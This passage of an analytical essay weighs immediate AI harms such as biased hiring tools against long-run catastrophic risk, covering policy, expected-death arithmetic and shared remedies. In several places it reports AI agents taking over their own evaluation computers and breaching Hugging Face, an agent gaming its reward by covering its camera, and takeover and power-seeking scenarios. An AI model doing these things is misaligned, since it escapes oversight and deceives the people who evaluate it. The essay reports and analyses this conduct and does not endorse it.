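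Congress has not yet passed a law that overrides state AI laws, and a bargain over one may soon require the states to give up less. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a change to the FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. She has not released the full text, so it isn't clear who would decide which laws are more protective. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so supporters of frontier rules may not have to give up much to get them.

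Another option is to divide the work, as Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote the failed bill, proposed at a debate on 1 December. States would keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, while the federal government would deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that an industry representative at the same debate wanted one consistent national standard. Fiefia's plan would avoid directly trading one kind of protection for another, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

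Congress could also neglect immediate harms by devoting its limited time to frontier models. This would be much harder to detect than a clause that cancels a state law. States considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA, a technology trade group. Those totals rule out a general halt in AI legislation, but they don't show how many more laws on immediate harms the states would have passed if they had heard less about catastrophic risks.

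### How to measure displacement in institutions

A better study would follow the same institutions over several years. Researchers could record every grant a large group of foundations has made since 2018 and classify each by the harm it addressed. They could then compare foundations that began funding work on long-run risks in 2023 with similar ones that didn't. In this invented example, both groups increase their spending on immediate harms.

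| Foundations | Immediate harms, before 2023 | Immediate harms, after 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began funding long-run work | $10 million | $12 million | +$2 million |
| Did not | $10 million | $15 million | +$5 million |

The estimated displacement is $3 million, although nobody cut a budget. The estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Foundations that were already losing interest in discrimination may have been quicker to take up long-run risks. If so, the estimate would wrongly include a decline that began before the new interest. Records from before 2023 would help show whether this happened.

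The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's grant programme in November 2022 could provide a cleaner test of how funding affects researchers' careers, because people working on long-run risks suddenly lost funding for reasons unrelated to the importance of their work. If the money had been drawing them away from immediate harms, those who lost it should have moved to bias or medical safety more often than similar researchers whose funding continued. ChatGPT came out in the same month, but it affected both groups.

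To study this in lawmaking, researchers could randomly assign the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States to receive a briefing on extinction, on discrimination, on both or on neither, and then count the bills each legislator sponsored over the next two sessions. Legislators can sponsor and promote only so many bills, so the experiment would measure a real choice, unlike a survey that asks people to rate harms. Legislators also talk to their colleagues, so a briefing could influence those who received a different one. Giving everyone in a chamber the same briefing would reduce this problem, but there are only 99 state chambers, so the study could probably detect only a large effect.

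## Arguments for and against treating the two as competing priorities

If a foundation spends $10 million on better sepsis alarms, it can't spend that money on research into controlling advanced AI. It faces this choice regardless of how concern about extinction has affected past budgets. People who accept the same facts about both harms could still give the foundation opposite advice if they disagree about how to compare the harms.

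### Expected deaths and the next grant

A small chance of a vast loss can outweigh a certain but smaller one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave AI a 1% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid, and a 0.08% chance if it is slow. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so the expected deaths are at least:

- rapid progress: 0.01 × 820 million = 8.2 million
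- slow progress: 0.0008 × 820 million = 656,000

These figures are only illustrative, and whether they exceed the death toll from an everyday danger like road crashes depends on the scenario. If a catastrophe killed the same share of people in every country, Americans would account for about 340,000 of the expected deaths under rapid progress and about 27,000 under slow progress. At the 2025 rate, about 183,000 people will die on American roads in five years.

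In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a potential failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers had been aiming for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on risk taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. AI has no clear equivalent of a flight, but even if the experts' 0.08% risk of a disaster smaller than extinction were spread over 100 new frontier models, each model would carry 80 times the risk of a serious accident on a single flight.

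Price's rule is about when to take a danger seriously, not whether to put it before others. Accepting many false alarms makes sense when, as in medical triage, most of them have only small downsides. Some precautions against catastrophe also have small downsides, such as testing a model for knowledge of weapons. Others, such as halting AI research for years, could lead to deaths by delaying new medicines, so they may require a higher probability of catastrophe to justify them.

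The foundation also needs to know how much harm the next $10 million would prevent. In this invented example, the smaller problem is the better choice.

| | Missed sepsis | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the grant | 20,000 | 8.2 million |
| Share of them the grant prevents | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Deaths prevented | 20 | about 8 |

If the second grant prevented one death in 400,000 instead of one in a million, it would be slightly better than the first. Nobody can measure a research grant's effect that precisely, or even be sure that it would reduce the risk. Research meant to make AI safer can also speed up its development. For example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way to train models to behave as people want. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks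 AI’s “dangerous moment”*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton credits this technique with making the public release of today's chatbots possible.

Preventing an unlikely disaster can still be the better choice when the remedy is known and cheap. According to a 2019 report prepared for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, and cited in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, while adequate preparation would cost most countries an estimated $1 to $2 per person per year. At $2 per person, preparing the whole world would cost about $16 billion a year. If a pandemic killed 50 million people once a century and preparation halved the deaths, preparation would save an average of 250,000 lives a year, at about $66,000 each.

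Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter, accept calculations like this for pandemics but not for existential risk from AI. They think governments badly underinvest in protection against catastrophes whose causes are well understood, including some that AI makes worse. Their view partly supports both sides, since the foundation might do more good by preparing for an engineered virus than by studying superintelligence or auditing another hiring tool.

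### How far the probabilities can move

The estimate of 8.2 million deaths depends on a 1% probability, and estimates of such probabilities vary widely. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. Using the mean instead of the median would more than triple the expected harm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience before a Harvard event, though these people had chosen to attend and were asked a slightly different question.

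One person's estimate can also be hard to determine. In September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November he called the three-year risk "high" and said any number would only express a subjective opinion.

Long arguments also magnify small disagreements. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading argument for an AI takeover, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided into six steps:

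1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Well-aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents seek power over people.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Someone who gives each of the six steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall probability of 0.8^6, or about 26%. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance gets 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. The second person isn't much more sceptical about any one step, but their estimate of the expected harm is about 17 times smaller.

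Price answers that risk managers always have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities when they can't avoid a choice, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He is right, but this is a reason to look for grants that would do well across a wide range of probabilities. It doesn't justify treating the 8.2 million as a measurement that outranks every smaller number.

### Evidence and justice

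The evidence about immediate harms is much better than the evidence about long-run ones. An auditor can count how many women a hiring tool rejects, change the tool and count again. Obermeyer's team did something similar with software that underestimated Black patients' needs. No one can check in this way whether a grant to reduce long-run risks has prevented a catastrophe.

Many immediate harms also fall on people who had no say in the technology and have little power to challenge it. Müller and Spielkamp's AlgorithmWatch position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argues that violations of these people's basic rights can't simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere. On this view, a company must stop its software from discriminating even if the same engineers could prevent more harm by working on something else.

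They also object to expected-harm calculations that include future generations. If a trillion people could live in the future, a grant that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion has an expected gain of 100 lives. That is five times as many as the sepsis grant would save, though the change in risk is far too small for anyone to detect. Müller and Spielkamp say such a framework is "designed to override" concern for present harms.

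This is a strong objection to longtermism, but a much weaker one to an argument based on the 8.2 million expected deaths, which would all happen by 2030. Rights aren't a reason to prioritise only immediate harms either, because someone killed by an engineered virus in 2029 has at least as strong a claim to protection as someone a biased tool rejects today. A pandemic would also probably be worst for people who can't get good medical care.

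Demanding the kind of evidence available for hiring tools also fails when the first instance of a harm can't be reversed. Torben Swoboda and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that if superintelligent AI is an existential danger, humanity probably has only one chance to respond correctly. Regulators could not learn from an extinction as they did from the Cruise crash.

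Irreversibility is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show which action will work. Studying smaller incidents can help researchers learn how often models misbehave and test ways to stop them. Christiano told BetaKit that events such as the breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model had caused "very small-scale harms", and that more powerful systems behaving in the same way might cause irreversible ones. Evidence from such incidents is weaker than the evidence from an audit of a hiring tool, because a fix that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones, but it is much better than speculation.

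### The distraction argument

Critics have argued, mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues restated this argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, which the table lists with their replies. The second is that, if it has those effects, it distracts people from the harms AI is causing today.

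| Claimed effect | Reply |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment. | Funding for generative AI nearly octupled to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation. | They already had money and power, and executives in industries such as tobacco have usually played risks down. |
| Companies steer public debate towards future risks. | They also react to immediate harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it took a faulty image generator offline in 2024. |
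| Politicians focus on laws for future AI. | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

They also doubt the second premise, because giving attention and money to one harm doesn't always take them away from another. Concern about extinction could increase support for regulating AI in general.

Some of these replies are weaker than they look. California has since passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, so the 2024 veto is now weak evidence. Swoboda and colleagues also suggest other causes for several of the effects but don't test them. Their version of the second premise assumes that all four effects occur, but critics need only one that diverts attention. A critic could drop the claim about investment and still object that politicians spend too much time on future AI. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which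 published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, although this doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

The paper acknowledges some real trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic material from training data could reduce immediate harms while doing little about existential risk, so a team with time for only one project has to choose. Overall, though, it finds the argument's claims largely unsupported, which broadly matches the limited evidence from experiments and grants.

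The argument still has thoughtful supporters, such as Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. In an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he said that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". But he fears that if the public debate is entirely about whether AI will kill everyone, nobody will discuss how to make it assist workers instead of replacing them. His concern is reasonable even if no foundation has cut any grants, because employers are making those decisions now and may find them hard to reverse.

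Recent news coverage gives this concern only partial support. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, cyberattacks by groups of AI agents in the summer of 2026 received far less coverage than a later resignation accompanied by predictions of existential catastrophe. But the cyberattacks had received little attention even before the resignation, so it can't have caused their neglect. The newsletter attributes the neglect to the public's low interest in AI. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advances in technology as the most important issue.

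In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considered attention, money and talent separately. She accepted that the two kinds of work might compete for media attention, and would have been happy for the media to stop writing about superintelligence. But she argued that they hardly competed for money or talent, because the main donors to long-run work would not have funded research on bias, and the two fields attracted different people. The field of advanced AI safety was still very small in 2018, so its effect on talent could easily have grown since. Müller and Spielkamp think it now attracts outsized resources, and cite $336 million that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had directed to safety research. That money displaced work on immediate harms only if some of it would otherwise have funded such work, so Krakovna's point about donors still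 applies.

### If the long run is three years away

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a "high risk" that AI would take over within three years (transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be about even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes the real chance is much lower because he doesn't expect them to go that fast.

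If Christiano is right, the usual distinction between immediate and long-run harms no longer holds. The EU's obligations for hiring software start in December 2027, when more than a third of his three-year period will have passed. An official could no longer reasonably deal with bias first and leave loss of control to a successor.

Christiano's September estimates imply that the danger is also rising. If the risk is 4% in the first year and 15% over three, it must average about 6% a year over the next two. But the same estimates leave an 85% chance that no such disaster happens by late 2029. In that case people will still be applying for jobs and going to hospital, so immediate harms still matter even if timelines are short. Short timelines mainly favour work on catastrophe that can produce results within months over research that needs a decade.

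Christiano's case depends heavily on AI automating AI research. Infobae reports some of his evidence, including results on a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now does about 40%. Christiano also said that AI had made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

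In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative. But they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. For example, even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, testing them on patients still takes years. They also see a growing gap in AI's performance between tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

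That experiment is a good reason to doubt that progress in mathematics will carry over directly to AI research. Christiano accepts that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), though he points out that it attracts more money and attention. Organisations' slow adoption of AI is less reassuring, because it protects people best against harms that require someone to adopt the technology, such as mass layoffs, and much less against cyberattacks. A hospital can delay a diagnostic tool by refusing to buy it, but an AI agent got into Hugging Face's systems without the company's agreement.

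Thorstad questions a different part of the case, whether AI systems would try to take over. Power is useful for almost any goal, but people who want money don't usually rob banks, because they also care about other things. An argument for takeover therefore has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would accept the ruin of humanity to get it. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't show this, and notes that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research.

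A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do under pressure to score well. In the incident that led to the Hugging Face breach, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. 80,000 Hours says this followed much the same course as a takeover attempt would, but that two main escalations were missing: the agents didn't see humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely. These missing escalations are close to what Thorstad thinks nobody has shown. The incident therefore makes dangerous behaviour by AI agents more credible but doesn't settle the main disagreement.

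Others think humanity can wait because it will have several chances to intervene, for example by refusing to build a superintelligence, keeping it away from weapons or turning it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances are unreliable, since a superintelligence might manipulate people or find its own resources. The most dependable chances come before anyone builds a superintelligence. If Christiano's dates are right, those will come in the next year or two, while many governments are still setting up their first AI rules.

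### Present harms as causes of later ones

Some immediate harms may make a catastrophe more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that may not directly threaten humanity's future but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead the countries involved to use or develop weapons of mass destruction.

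Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways existing AI could have this effect. Rivalry over AI between the United States and China could weaken cooperation and tempt developers to neglect safety. Large technology companies can become hard for governments to control, as when Facebook restricted Australian news outlets in 2021 during a dispute over a proposed law. AI surveillance can give a government much more power over its citizens.

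AI-generated disinformation could add to the risk of a catastrophe by making governments less likely to cooperate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 3% if governments cooperate and 6% if they don't. If disinformation raises the chance that they won't cooperate from 40% to 50%, the overall chance of a catastrophe rises from 4.2% to 4.5%.

- Without the disinformation: 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 6% = 4.2%
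- With it: 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 6% = 4.5%

If disinformation makes catastrophe more likely, someone who cared only about catastrophe would have a reason to fight it. The strength of that reason depends on quantities nobody has measured. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that causal paths like this one are plausible, but they don't estimate how much each adds to the risk or account for the ways AI could help prevent disasters.

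Only some immediate harms are significant risk factors for catastrophe. Disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power have fairly clear links to it, while a missed heart attack has almost none. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could then lead to a failure to deal with existential threats. Widespread discrimination could contribute to this, but one biased hiring tool would make very little difference. The harm to applicants is a better reason to fight discrimination, and making the case depend on a distant link to extinction would weaken it.

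Immediate and long-run harms can also share a technical cause. Thorstad describes an AI agent that researchers rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. Obermeyer's team found the same kind of mistake in software that predicted patients' costs when hospitals wanted to know their needs. In both cases the system did well on a measure that differed from what people wanted, and Christiano fears that stronger systems will pursue high scores in the same way.

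Better measurement helps with all of these problems, but not equally. Obermeyer's team could compare predicted costs with patients' actual illnesses. Developers may have no such check on a system that understands more than its examiners do, particularly if it can hide what it is doing. Fixing a biased proxy in a hospital is therefore useful practice for aligning advanced AI, but success there is weak evidence that the same methods will keep working on more capable systems.

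### Remedies that serve both purposes, and some that don't

*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) argues that governments can regulate immediate harms and prepare for later ones at the same time. Once a country has a law on AI, legislators can amend it as new dangers appear instead of starting from nothing. People who don't usually care about privacy or discrimination may also support regulation because they worry about catastrophe.

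Saeri and colleagues give red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as an example of a remedy for both immediate and long-run harms. It can reveal toxic answers, dangerous knowledge and how easily someone can manipulate the model. They also recommend liability and compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay for harm that the public now bears.

The table shows how five remedies would affect each kind of harm.

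| Remedy | Immediate harms | Long-run risks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can find biased or unsafe answers | Can find dangerous knowledge or sabotage |
| Incident reporting | Reveals repeated crashes or errors | Reveals early signs of loss of control |
| Liability | Compensates victims and rewards care | Rewards care, but no company could pay for a pandemic |
| Hiring audit | Measures unequal selection rates | Almost no effect |
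| Limit on training new models | Leaves existing tools in use | Could delay dangerous capabilities |

Even remedies that help with both harms need separate work for each. An examiner can't find racial bias and sabotage with the same questions, and has limited time for testing. A reporting law could cover crashes and breaches by AI agents, but if it required a report only after a death, officials might never hear about the breaches. Shared remedies reduce the competition between the two kinds of work, but someone still has to decide what to test first.

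The two priorities diverge most clearly in the last two rows of the table. A bias audit of a hiring tool does not test whether the underlying model would help someone make a virus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international response to the danger from future systems, but stopping companies from building superintelligence would not correct biased hiring tools already on the market, and could prolong some immediate harms. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, some of the newest models showed no significant racial gap, so a halt at an earlier stage might have left employers with more biased models.

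Some people argue that AI becomes dangerous mainly when people build, use or regulate it carelessly, so fixing these ordinary human failings would deal with both kinds of harm and existential risk needs little work of its own. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing carelessness would prevent many serious harms, but reply that one may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Training hospital staff to question AI advice reduces one kind of carelessness, but not the kind that leads a developer to leave a model's weights poorly protected.

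Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. It may also serve both priorities better than most of the remedies above. A hospital that can work without its computers is safer in an ordinary power cut and in a large cyberattack, whoever or whatever caused it. But resilience can't undo extinction or a permanent loss of control, so someone who thinks those are likely will still want limits on AI training.

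### Working together without agreeing

Price recommends a coordinated approach to AI risks and notes that Henrik Sætra and John Danaher have made a similar argument. They propose that the two sides use companies' existing risk-management methods. Analysts would place every danger, from biased hiring to runaway AI, on one chart by likelihood and impact. An organisation could then reduce each danger, accept it, pass it to someone else (for example, through insurance), or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company already does something similar when it prevents spills this year while preparing for changes that could eventually end its business.

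A shared chart would make disagreements easier to see. A critic who put extinction in the "unlikely" column would have to say how unlikely, and Christiano would have to defend putting it somewhere else. But the chart can't provide the missing probabilities, and a single column for severe impacts could hide the difference between a thousand deaths and a billion. People who think rights can't be traded off may also reject using such a chart at all. Sætra and Danaher recognise that choosing which risks to measure can be a political act, and want people to separate arguments about a risk's size from arguments about who benefits from discussing it.

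Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the two groups could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for cases in which people support the same decision for different reasons. One legislator might vote for independent audits of AI because of discrimination and another because of biological weapons. Neither would have to accept the other's view of the future, or even think the other's concern is important.

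This approach suits broad measures such as audits and whistleblower protection, but the disagreement can return when officials put them into practice. A law that required only an "independent audit" could satisfy both legislators until someone had to decide whether the auditors should spend their time on selection rates or on weapons tests. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for both and funding them separately. They would still have to bargain over a limit on training, because someone who cares mainly about biased hiring gets little from it.
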